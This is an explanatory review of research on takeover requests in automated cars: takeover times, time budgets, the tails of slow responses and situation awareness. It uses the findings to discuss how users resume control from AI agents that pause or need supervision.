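# Takeover requests in automated driving as evidence on people resuming control from AI agents

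## Handing control back to a driver or to the user of an agent

A takeover request is a signal from an automated car for the driver to resume control. Cars issue it because their automation works only on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather, and a trip can go beyond those limits while the driver is busy with something else. Since about 2010, researchers have published a fast-growing number of studies of these requests, many using driving simulators. They measure how quickly the driver responds, how much of the traffic situation the driver has understood, and how well the driver steers and brakes afterwards.

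An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task for a user by acting in software, for example by filling in forms, editing files or sending messages. Sometimes the agent stops partway, and a user who has been doing other things has to take over the work, much as a driver does after a takeover request.

Two hypothetical cases show how handing control back to a driver resembles handing it back to the user of an agent. In the first, a driver is reading an article on the car's centre screen while the car keeps its lane on a motorway at 60 km/h. Roadworks have closed that lane 150 metres ahead, and the automation cannot change lanes, so the car sounds a chime and displays a red symbol to tell the driver to take over. At that speed, the car will reach the roadworks in nine seconds.

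In the other case, a man has told an agent to book a train and a hotel for a conference. The agent has bought the train ticket, chosen a hotel and filled in half the booking form. At the payment page, it stops and asks him to continue. He has spent the last twenty minutes on his email, and he did not choose the dates, room type or cancellation rule on the form.

### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body for the car industry, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Research on takeovers focuses on Levels 2 and 3, where the car steers, accelerates and brakes. A Level 2 driver must supervise throughout, while a Level 3 driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. China's own six-level scale makes the same distinction. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), a ministry official explains that a Level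 3 driver need not monitor the road continuously and only has to respond when the system requests it.

Whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel is not a reliable sign of a system's automation level. BMW's motorway assistant lets the driver let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but it is a Level 2 system because the driver must keep watching the traffic. Level 3 systems also restrict what the driver may do. *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, from People's Daily Online, describes the Arcfox Alpha S, a Chinese Level 3 car whose driver may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or undo the belt. The car issues a takeover request if it detects any of these, so the driver's behaviour can trigger a request as well as road conditions.

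A Level 3 driver can rely on a request to start a takeover, but a Level 2 driver has to notice when one is needed, because the car may drift out of its lane without warning. Errors that occur without a warning are called silent failures, and agents produce them too.

### Level 3 cars at the end of 2026

Very few people have ever owned a Level 3 car, and in late 2026 a private buyer in Germany, the United States or China probably cannot order a new one. BMW left its system, Personal Pilot L3, out of the facelifted 7 Series because demand was low (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026). BMW's own overview lists the system as available from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. It worked only in Germany, on approved stretches of motorway, in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h.

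Mercedes-Benz had sold Drive Pilot in Germany since May 2022, at first with the same speed limit and later at up to 95 km/h. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the updated S-Class and EQS came without it and that the company plans a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date. Consumer Reports also lists Drive Pilot as not currently offered on the S-Class. Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz získal v Německu povolení pro asistenta, který zvládá celou trasu* describes Drive Pilot as still on offer, but it mentions this only in passing in an article about a Level 2 system and names no model, so the more specific reports deserve more weight.

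Other Western makers have only plans. Ford and General Motors are aiming for 2028, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026), which also classifies the system in Tesla's customer cars as Level 2. Tesla promises that those cars will drive unsupervised next year, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

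China is slowly moving in the other direction. In December 2025 it approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for pilot operation on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing. A second batch of approvals was still in progress in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Changan's head of driving technology, Tao Ji, said that the safety rules for selling such cars to consumers were still unsettled and that he expected use at scale next year at the earliest, according to 聯合新聞網's *長安汽車賀剛：預計智駕行業2028年完成首輪洗牌 僅剩五六家方案商*.

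Carmakers give cost and weak demand as their reasons. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) adds liability, because the manufacturer is responsible for the car while Level 3 is active. This pushes makers towards narrow operating limits, which leave customers few chances to use the system.

Experiments on Level 3 takeovers mostly study people in simulators and test cars, and hardly anyone has used a Level 3 system for as long as a year. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how a practised owner would respond to the two-hundredth request. Level 2 systems are much more common. In China they had reached 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles by July 2026, according to ministry figures in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Findings about drivers who supervise a car and must catch its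 errors therefore apply to something a great many people do every day.

### A takeover, step by step

In the 2021 conference paper *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 experimental papers on Level 3 automation and sorted their measures into three stages.

In the orientation stage, the driver notices the takeover request and turns away from the non-driving task (whatever the driver is doing while the car drives, in this case reading). Researchers measure the time from the chime that signals the request to the first eye movement away from the task, and to the moment the eyes first rest on the road. Some also time the first hand movement. Cao and colleagues regard these responses as intuitive, meaning that the driver reacts before knowing what the problem is.

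The next stage is called initialization. The driver puts their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal, glances at the side mirror to see whether the next lane is free, decides whether to brake or steer, and makes the first deliberate input.

The action execution stage runs from that input to the end of the manoeuvre, for instance until the car is in the next lane. In this stage, researchers measure how well the driver responds rather than how quickly. A common measure is the minimum time to collision, the smallest number of seconds that separated the car from an impact, assuming that car and obstacle both kept their speed. Others are the hardest braking, the number of steering reversals, and how far the car wandered within its lane. The driver is driving normally again only when the wandering has settled, and a quick first input does not guarantee that.

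In real takeovers, the three stages overlap. A driver may grip the wheel before looking properly at the road.

**Takeover time** is the time from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first steering, braking or button input. It covers the first two stages. The international standard ISO 21959 ends the interval at "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). Some end it when the driver physically re-engages with the controls, by putting a hand on the wheel or pressing a button. Others end it at the first conscious steering or braking. Liang and colleagues prefer the second reading because, they argue, returning the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex.

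The choice of definition matters when comparing studies. Among the papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, 25 timed the first manoeuvre and 30 timed the moment the driver switched the automation off. A definition that counts button presses covers both groups, but a driver who presses a button has responded to the request and may not yet have decided what to do. Studies that time the first manoeuvre also use different thresholds for it. The most frequent are turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal to 10 per cent of its travel, but one study used a quarter of a degree of steering and another used 10 degrees. A driver who turns the wheel gradually will appear faster with the quarter-degree threshold than with the 10-degree one, even if the behaviour is the same.

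**Time budget** is the time between the request and the moment the automation reaches its limit or a collision would occur. On the motorway it is the nine seconds. If the driver first touches the brake after three seconds, the takeover time is three seconds, and six seconds and 100 metres remain for the manoeuvre itself:

time budget = takeover time + time left to act

The time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car would reach the hazard, depends largely on when engineers program the car to issue the request. The takeover time, which is how long the driver takes to resume control, averages a few seconds in experiments but varies widely. If the budget is shorter than the takeover time, the driver resumes control too late. If it is only slightly longer, the driver has little time left to avoid a collision. The car can lengthen the budget by slowing down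 while it waits, and a Level 3 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver never responds.

### What the person knows at that moment

None of these times measures whether the driver understood the situation. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. On the motorway, the first level is seeing the barrier ahead and a van in the mirror. The second is understanding that the lane ends and that the van is going faster than the car. The third is anticipating that the van will be alongside in two seconds, so the driver should brake first and change lanes behind it. A driver who reaches only the first level may react quickly but steer into the van.

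The levels also apply to the hotel booking. The man may read the word "non-refundable" on the form and press "pay" without considering what it means for him. Or he may also understand that it applies to the room the agent picked, and foresee that he will lose the money if the conference moves by a day.

Awareness is harder to measure than time. Researchers often infer it from where drivers look, and Cao and colleagues list the first glance at the side mirror as one indicator. But a driver can look at a van without registering its speed.

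The related term "out of the loop" describes a person's position rather than their knowledge. It applies to someone who is neither controlling a process nor following it closely enough to take control at once. The driver who is reading is out of the loop with the car maker's permission. A Level 2 driver who is daydreaming is also out of the loop, but is breaking the rules and may not realize it.

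### How a user steps in on an agent

An agent works in a cycle. It observes its environment, such as a web page or a program's output, chooses an action, carries it out, and repeats this until it finishes or stops. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the interfaces of 22 such systems. Two of the controls it describes let a user intervene in this cycle: interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, in which the user assumes control of the environment where the agent was working or of particular steps in its plan. For example, users of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, could take over the browser and click and type in it themselves.

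In a third form, between these two, the user leaves the agent running but gives it a new instruction, such as to look for a hotel nearer the station. Stepping in means interrupting, redirecting or personally continuing a task that an agent is carrying out. In a handback, the user then returns control to the agent, or a driver switches the automation back on.

Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may be in the middle of an action when the user presses stop, so the designer has to decide whether the agent aborts the action, finishes the current step or undoes what it has just done. A user who takes over partway through a payment needs to know which of these the agent did.

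Who starts the exchange matters a good deal. Sometimes the agent does, by handing over a step that it cannot or should not do, as at the hotel's payment page. It may also show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent carries it out. This requires much less of the user than a takeover request, because the user makes one decision and the agent carries on. In some systems, users can write their own rules for when the agent must ask, or let it approve its own actions.

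At other times, the user takes over without a prompt. For example, a user might glance at the browser, see that the agent is booking the wrong week, and stop it. Like a Level 2 driver, the user has to be watching and has to recognise the error. Some agents deliberately require this on sensitive sites such as banks and email, where they switch to what Feng and colleagues call watch mode and the user must supervise directly. Feng and colleagues compare this with the supervision that Tesla's driving system requires, and warn that users may grow complacent or distracted in the same way.

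One driving literature covers people who receive a takeover request, and another covers people who have to notice for themselves that they should take over. Agent users are in both positions, sometimes within a single task. The driving evidence may apply to them at some steps of a takeover and not at others. A stopped agent usually waits, while a car keeps moving towards the barrier, so findings about how many seconds drivers need may mean little for the man with the booking form, even if findings about what people fail to grasp after looking away describe him well.

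## How long drivers take to respond to a takeover request

Researchers have measured takeover time more often than any other part of a takeover. In a typical experiment, drivers make their first input about three seconds after the request. But the average varies widely between experiments, and some drivers take several times as long as others in the same experiment.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected results from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Earlier reviews had covered at most 25 studies. Many of the 129 studies tested drivers under several conditions, such as with and without a phone in hand, so they produced 520 mean takeover times in total. These means average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

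The tasks behind these numbers differed widely. The highest mean comes from an experiment in which the takeover request was a 60-second countdown, and drivers took about a third of that time to respond. In another experiment, the drivers' only task was to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 seconds on average.

Zhang and colleagues included only experiments in which drivers had their hands off the wheel and had to take over because of a request or a critical event on the road. Steering, braking and pressing a button all counted as taking over. They excluded experiments in which the hazard came into view before the request, because the driver could have been responding to either. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the rest used simulators.

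### Three ways of comparing the studies

Zhang and colleagues analysed this material in three ways, each with a different weakness.

Zhang and colleagues' within-study analysis compares two conditions of the same experiment. If the conditions differ only in whether drivers hold a tablet, the difference in mean takeover time is an effect of the tablet. The analysis averages such differences across studies for 21 pairs of conditions. These comparisons can show causes, but each uses only 4 to 17 studies.

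Their between-study analysis correlates all the mean takeover times with 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' age and the type of request. It uses far more data, but the experiments differ in many ways at once, which can produce odd results. For example, drivers averaged 3.43 seconds when they only had to keep the car in its lane on a straight road, but 2.66 seconds when they had to decide between braking and steering. This is probably because experimenters mostly put the harder decisions into urgent scenarios, and urgency makes drivers respond sooner.

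The last analysis is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effects of several features together. It can at least partly separate the effect of urgency from that of the difficulty of the decision, and it allows for some studies having slower drivers throughout for reasons nobody recorded. But it can adjust only for what Zhang and colleagues could code from the papers, which did not include, for example, how tired the drivers were or how loud the request was.

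An effect that appears in all three analyses is unlikely to be an accident of a few small experiments or to come from some other difference between studies. The effects of urgency and handheld devices appear clearly in all three. The effect of visual tasks is less clear, because the correlation between visual tasks and takeover time across studies is only 0.13. However, all three analyses use the same 129 studies, so a flaw that the studies share could affect all three. For example, nearly all participants were in simulators, where they could not get hurt.

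### What makes drivers slower or faster

The table lists the main within-study effects. A plus sign means that drivers took longer.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget against a shorter one | +1.35 s | six or more |
| Handheld device against none | +1.33 s | six or more |
| Visual task without a handheld device against no task | +0.29 s | six or more |
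| Second takeover against the first | −1.00 s | six or more |
| Any takeover request against none | −0.58 s | six or more |
| Request with sound against a visual-only request | −1.41 s | five or fewer |
| Request with vibration against a visual-only request | −1.41 s | five or fewer |
| Eyes closed beforehand against alert with no task | +1.19 s | five or fewer |
| Request the driver could anticipate against one they could not | −0.54 s | five or fewer |
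| Other traffic against an empty road | +0.49 s | five or fewer |

The effects that rest on six or more studies are all statistically significant. Effects that rest on five or fewer could not have reached significance, whatever the experiments found. Five studies would all point in the same direction by chance about 6 per cent of the time, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way, and the usual threshold for significance is 5 per cent.

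**Handheld devices** slow drivers far more than a screen fixed to the car does. A driver with a phone has to put it down before moving a hand to the wheel. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the request. Tasks that load working memory had no significant effect on takeover time in the mixed model. Takeover time therefore depends heavily on where the driver's hands are and is a poor guide to how much the driver has understood.

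Practice makes drivers about a second faster by their second takeover. Only the within-study analysis measured this, because practice was not one of the 18 features in the other two analyses. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had already done one that day. A driver who gets a request after months without one is more like a participant in a first trial, and will probably be slower than the overall average suggests.

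**Sound and vibration** reach a driver who is looking elsewhere and may miss a symbol on the dashboard. There is good evidence that they shorten response times, but the estimate of 1.41 seconds is probably too high. In the mixed model, adding sound to the request shortens the mean response time from 2.66 to 2.15 seconds. Yoon and colleagues (2019), whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, found a smaller reduction. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 2.23 seconds to respond to a sound. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of signal matters relatively little, and that engineers would achieve more by making sure drivers are prepared and trained.

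**The level of automation** also affects response time, which averaged 2.14 seconds in Level 2 experiments and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already, and Level 3 experiments tend to give drivers more time and more to do.

The mixed model gives a rough figure for the driver who was reading on the centre screen when roadworks closed the lane ahead. It adds up effects on the natural logarithm of the takeover time, T:

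ln T = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3) − 0.213 (request with sound) + 0.098 (visual task) − 0.219 (time budget of 8 to 15 seconds) + 0.182 (other traffic to consider) = 1.195

T is therefore e^1.195, or about 3.3 seconds, which leaves 5.7 of the nine seconds for the manoeuvre. If the driver is reading on a handheld phone, the model adds 0.231 to the logarithm, which multiplies the takeover time by 1.26. The time rises to about 4.2 seconds, leaving 4.8. These figures are averages for a group of drivers in an average study. The model left large differences between studies unexplained, so another experiment with the same set-up could easily produce a mean a second higher or lower.

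### Why takeover time rises with the time budget

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time available, according to an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton whose figures Zhang and colleagues report. At the time budgets experimenters most often chose, mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with 3 seconds available, 2.05 with 4, 2.69 with 6, and 3.04 with 7.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala drew in a 2000 review of research on braking in ordinary cars. He separated how fast drivers can respond from how fast they have reason to respond. When drivers have time to spare, they check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take over. Mean takeover time therefore depends on both ability and motivation, and a high mean may come from drivers who were sensibly using the time they had.

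Part of the rise may come from the way researchers record the times. If the car will hit an obstacle after four seconds, no driver can have a takeover time of six seconds. Some participants in these experiments never reacted, and the reported means leave them out. Short time budgets therefore exclude the slowest responses, which makes drivers as a group look faster than they are.

Removing the deadline can show how motivation affects response time. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers with no hazard approaching. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car asked them to resume control. They took substantially longer than drivers in the published experiments with urgent scenarios, and their response times were longer and more variable when they were reading.

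*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) reports self-paced takeover times from a simulator study, also with 26 drivers. The researchers told drivers to comply with a request only when they felt it was safe. Takeover times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds, with a median of 4.56. The slowest driver may have been inattentive or may have been waiting for a good moment, and it is impossible to tell which from the time alone.

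Urgent scenarios come closer to measuring how fast drivers can respond. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to respond when a collision was at most eight seconds away or the experimenter had told them to respond as fast as possible. They took 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger or at least 15 seconds to spare. Drivers who respond in a hurry may brake or steer too hard, so the faster responses do not make urgent requests better.

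Motivation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age in the six studies that compared older with younger drivers, even though older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. The researchers suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait, or may become less absorbed in what they are doing.

*Investigation of older driver’s take-over control performance in highly automated vehicles* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) found that drivers aged 60 to 81 took 4.33 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, compared with 3.61 seconds for drivers aged 20 to 35. Participants read aloud from a tablet beside the steering wheel. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment, which found no age effect, had asked drivers questions over a hands-free phone, and that this may not have taken older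 drivers' attention off the road completely.

### The slowest drivers

If an engineer sets the time budget equal to the average takeover time, many drivers will have no time to act. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a press release about Eriksson and Stanton's research, urges designers to consider the range of times as well as the average. Few papers publish every individual time, but a mean and a standard deviation are enough to estimate how slow the slowest drivers are.

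In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a simulated car drove itself for one minute at 30 or 60 miles per hour, and then a stationary car blocked its lane. A voice and a red message told the driver to take over 20 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The 37 younger drivers took an average of 2.21 seconds to get their eyes on the road, their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals. They made their first deliberate input 1.4 seconds after that, so their mean takeover time was 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

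Takeover times do not follow a symmetrical bell curve. No one can respond in less than zero seconds, but a few people respond very late, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. A log-normal distribution has this shape. It is the distribution in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and Eriksson and colleagues used it for their own data. Its two parameters follow from the mean and the standard deviation:

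σ² = ln(1 + 1.79² / 3.61²) = 0.22, so σ = 0.47

μ = ln(3.61) − σ²/2 = 1.17

The median response time is e^1.17, or 3.2 seconds. The logarithm of 7 is 1.95, which is 1.65 standard deviations above μ. About 5 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about one response in twenty would take longer than 7 seconds. About one in a hundred would take longer than 9.6 seconds, the 99th percentile. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 99th percentile at only 7.8 seconds.

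This was a low-urgency test because the drivers had 20 seconds, and people facing a closer hazard would probably hurry. The result therefore does not show that one driver in twenty would crash if given only 7 seconds. But Li and colleagues had told participants to take over as soon as they received the request, so the slow drivers were not following an instruction to take their time.

The 3.61 seconds also combine four kinds of simulated weather. Li and colleagues report the younger drivers' results for each of them, and the same calculation can be repeated:

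| Weather | Mean (SD) | Estimated share above 7 s | Estimated 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.09 s (0.89) | 0.1% | 5.7 s |
| Rain | 3.34 s (1.12) | 0.8% | 6.8 s |
| Snow | 3.76 s (1.98) | 7% | 10.5 s |
| Fog | 4.24 s (2.52) | 12% | 13.1 s |

Most of the slowest takeovers thus come from snow and fog, when the drivers could see only 100 to 200 metres ahead. Between clear weather and fog, the mean rises by little more than a second, but the 99th percentile rises by more than seven seconds. The pattern may not hold for everyone, since the older drivers' times hardly changed with the weather, and across all 76 drivers the effect of weather on takeover time was not statistically significant. The percentiles are also extrapolations, because 37 people driving four times each are too few to measure the 99th percentile directly.

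Takeover times usually vary more in conditions where the mean is longer. Across the 397 conditions for which Zhang and colleagues had both figures, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time correlated at 0.82. Whatever slows the average driver usually slows the slowest drivers by more, so a high published mean probably indicates a long tail of slow responses as well. But Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot predict how often those occur.

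Regulators have made some allowance for slow responses. The UN's rule for automated lane-keeping systems, which Eriksson quotes in slides for the research project L3Pilot, makes a car wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its own minimum-risk manoeuvre. The estimated 99th-percentile response time is just under ten seconds for all four kinds of weather combined, but over ten seconds for fog alone.

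*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* nonetheless describes the average of 2.72 seconds as the least time a driver needs to regain control safely. On the log-normal estimate, almost two thirds of the younger drivers' responses in the experiment by Li and colleagues would have taken longer than that. The paper also reports tests of two real cars. When the cars reached the limits of their automation and drifted out of their lane, one gave its warning an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the shortest of the 520 mean response times that Zhang and colleagues collected was longer than either of these.

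### Later studies and real roads

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later reviewed 51 studies of takeovers at Levels 2 and 3, according to NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory. Their results partly agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. Takeover times were 64.7 per cent shorter with a takeover request than without one, and they rose by 1.8 per cent for each additional second of time budget. At that rate, ten more seconds of time budget would lengthen a 2.7-second takeover by about half a second, a much weaker effect than Zhang and colleagues found.

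The reviews also contradict each other on urgency and traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were 36.7 per cent longer for urgent requests, and shorter in heavier traffic. They suggest that drivers in heavy traffic are more alert.

They used meta-regression, which compares results across studies, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. The odd finding about hard decisions in the between-study analysis shows how easily that can happen. Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence here, and their results support Zhang and colleagues. Körber and colleagues (2016), whose results also appear in the review by Liang and colleagues, varied the traffic around the car directly. Young drivers without a non-driving task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The increase was similar for drivers talking on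 the phone and for older drivers. A driver with cars on both sides has to look around before choosing what to do.

Studies also disagree about the effect of road type. Sekadakis and Yannis found longer takeover times on highways, but in the simulator experiment *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, 18 drivers were slower in a city than on a highway. They were also slower after summarising the news than after listening to music or watching a video. This suggests that a mentally demanding task can delay drivers after all, although summarising the news may also have kept their eyes off the road for longer. The experiment had too few drivers to settle either question.

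Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, and times from real roads look much shorter. According to Liang and colleagues, Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That average is close to the bottom of the range, so the manufacturers with fast drivers must have supplied most of the cases.

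This figure comes from the manufacturers' test drivers, whose job is to watch an experimental car and take over when it fails. They were not reading, they expected failures, and they had practised. Eriksson and colleagues cite a very similar figure from Google, whose professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average over 272 takeovers. Both figures show how quickly trained, attentive people can respond, but they are very weak evidence of how quickly ordinary drivers would respond on real roads, especially an owner who has been watching a film.

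The on-road part of *Transition to Manual* is more informative about ordinary drivers. Besides testing 26 people in a simulator, Eriksson and colleagues had 12 people drive a Tesla Model S on British motorways with Autopilot on. A display in the car issued the same requests as the simulator, every 30 to 45 seconds, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds on the road, compared with 4.56 seconds in the simulator. The slowest response on the road took 15.41 seconds.

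Drivers may have responded faster on the road because the danger was real, but the two groups also had different ways to take over. In the simulator, drivers could switch the automation off only by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre of the car. In the Tesla, they could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk next to it. The Tesla drivers had also completed extended driver training, which the insurance required, and already had some experience of driver assistance. Any of these differences could account for part of the 1.5 seconds.

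Eriksson and colleagues conclude from strong correlations between the two sets of times that simulators are a valid tool for comparing conditions, but the correlations support this less than they appear to. Before calculating them, the researchers sorted the times in each set from fastest to slowest, and two lists sorted this way almost always correlate strongly. The result shows that the times were spread out in a similar pattern on the road and in the simulator, but not that holding a phone or having a longer time budget has the same effect in both, because these conditions did not vary in either group.

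Zhang and colleagues take a similar but more cautious view. They expect simulator studies to correctly identify what makes drivers respond faster or slower, but to be less reliable about how many seconds they take. Their collection includes only five studies in real cars, too few to test this properly.

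## What drivers know about the situation when they take over

A driver can grip the wheel and press the brake without knowing what is wrong. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers took on average half a second after the takeover request to look away from their non-driving task, a second and a half to put their hands on the wheel, and about three seconds to check a mirror (cited in Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*). The average takeover time, 2.72 seconds, is slightly shorter than the time to the mirror check. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that many drivers make their first input before they know whether anyone is beside them.

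Reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex and requires no information about the road. Understanding the traffic takes longer because drivers have to look through the windscreen and in three mirrors, one at a time. To tell whether a van in the mirror is gaining on them, they have to look at it at two different moments and compare what they saw.

Acting early can help, because a driver who brakes gently at once gains time to look around. But a driver who steers into the next lane without looking can have the same short takeover time.

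### How researchers measure awareness

The most widely used test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers freeze the simulation and blank the screens at a moment the driver cannot predict, then ask questions such as where the nearest car was and whether it was catching up. The technique tests knowledge directly, and in several studies people who scored higher also performed the task better.

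But the answers depend on memory. Gugerty (1998), whom Lu and colleagues cite, found that people forgot where cars had been while they were reporting the positions. Researchers also cannot freeze traffic on a real motorway, and a freeze in the middle of a takeover interrupts the behaviour they want to study.

The test also covers only what the experimenter thinks to ask. Questions about traffic do not show whether a driver knows what the automation has been doing. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice until the autopilot failed. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Until shortly before the fall, the pilot could have correctly answered questions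 about altitude and heading.

Recording gaze avoids the interruption because an eye tracker runs throughout the takeover. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* proposes using the number of fixations per second to monitor awareness while the car is moving. However, among the 21 people with usable gaze data in Lu and colleagues' study, neither the frequency of mirror glances nor the share of time spent looking at the road ahead correlated significantly with how accurately they remembered the traffic. With so few people, only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant.

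Other experiments use latent hazards, which are places where a danger could emerge. For example, a pedestrian may step out from behind a van parked just before a crossing. Researchers record whether the driver looks at the spot in advance. This comes closest to testing anticipation, the third level of awareness. However, it doesn't measure what the driver knows about the rest of the scene, and a driver may glance at the right spot by chance.

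Researchers can also ask drivers how aware they felt, but people are poor judges of their own awareness. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants who said they had too little time or found the task difficult were not significantly less accurate than the others at reproducing the traffic.

### Seconds needed to reconstruct the traffic

Lu and colleagues studied how long a person has to look at a motorway to learn where the other cars are and how fast they are going. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31 and recruited at an engineering university, 24 animated clips of a motorway seen from a car in the middle of three lanes. The car was travelling at about 100 km/h, with four or six other cars around it. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The screen then went black, and the participants placed the other cars on an overhead map of the road and marked whether each was slower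 than, faster than or as fast as their own.

Half the participants saw a longer version of each clip, and the other half saw a shorter version that ended at the same moment. Any difference between the groups on a clip was therefore not due to one group having harder traffic to remember.

The participants learned different things at different speeds:

- They remembered the cars' lanes better after 3 seconds than after 1, and longer clips brought no further improvement.
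- Their count of the cars improved up to about 7 seconds.
- The distances at which they placed the cars became more accurate up to about 12 seconds.
- Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. The longer version produced better speed judgements for 23 of the 24 clips.

The seven-second figure is slightly optimistic. Participants' counts improved by 0.54 standard deviations between 7 and 20 seconds, an improvement that only just missed the strict significance threshold Lu and colleagues had set because they were making 15 comparisons.

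Speed judgements improved by 0.19 standard deviations between 3 and 9 seconds, and by 1.43 between 9 and 20 seconds. The gaze data fit this pattern, since people divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors in the first few seconds and checked the mirrors less often later. Lu and colleagues conclude that people first find out where the cars are and only then follow individual cars for long enough to judge their speed.

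Drivers probably need less than twenty seconds to judge the speed differences that matter most. The other cars in the clips differed from the viewer's car by at most 9 km/h, and some by only 4.5 km/h. A car gaining at 4.5 km/h closes less than 4 metres in three seconds, which is hard to see in a mirror. A van approaching 40 km/h faster closes 33 metres in the same time, and a driver would probably notice it much sooner. The participants also had to place every car, whereas real drivers can often ignore cars behind them. Gugerty (1997) found that people remember the most hazardous cars best when there are many to keep track of.

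Other features of the experiment made the task easier than a real takeover. The participants were alert, had no phone or tablet to put down, knew what they would have to report, and did not have to drive. Lu and colleagues therefore think their results may underestimate the time a real driver needs. It is unclear which set of errors is larger, so the order in which people learn things about the traffic is more reliable than the exact number of seconds.

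According to the summary of a later experiment, *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. The clip results support that figure for knowing how many cars there are, but not how fast they are moving.

How long people take to feel ready varies too. In a pilot study for the clip experiment, seven people watched traffic and pressed the space bar when they felt they could safely take over. They generally felt ready within 12 seconds, and the shortest time was 3 seconds.

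### Hidden hazards

Remembering the traffic accurately is demanding, and even people who drive the whole way might not manage it. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) compared people who drove a simulated car throughout with people who had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers who resumed control needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving all along. So someone who takes over 4 seconds before such a hazard appears may have full control of the car and still be worse at spotting the pedestrian than an ordinary driver.

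*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a simulator study by Vlakveld and colleagues at SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, compared drivers who had 4 seconds between the request and the moment they had to drive with drivers who had 6. The fifty participants played a game on a tablet during a trip of about 45 minutes. The 4-second group looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards and the 6-second group at 47 per cent. The study had no group that drove manually throughout, so it does not show how many of these hazards drivers would have missed without automation.

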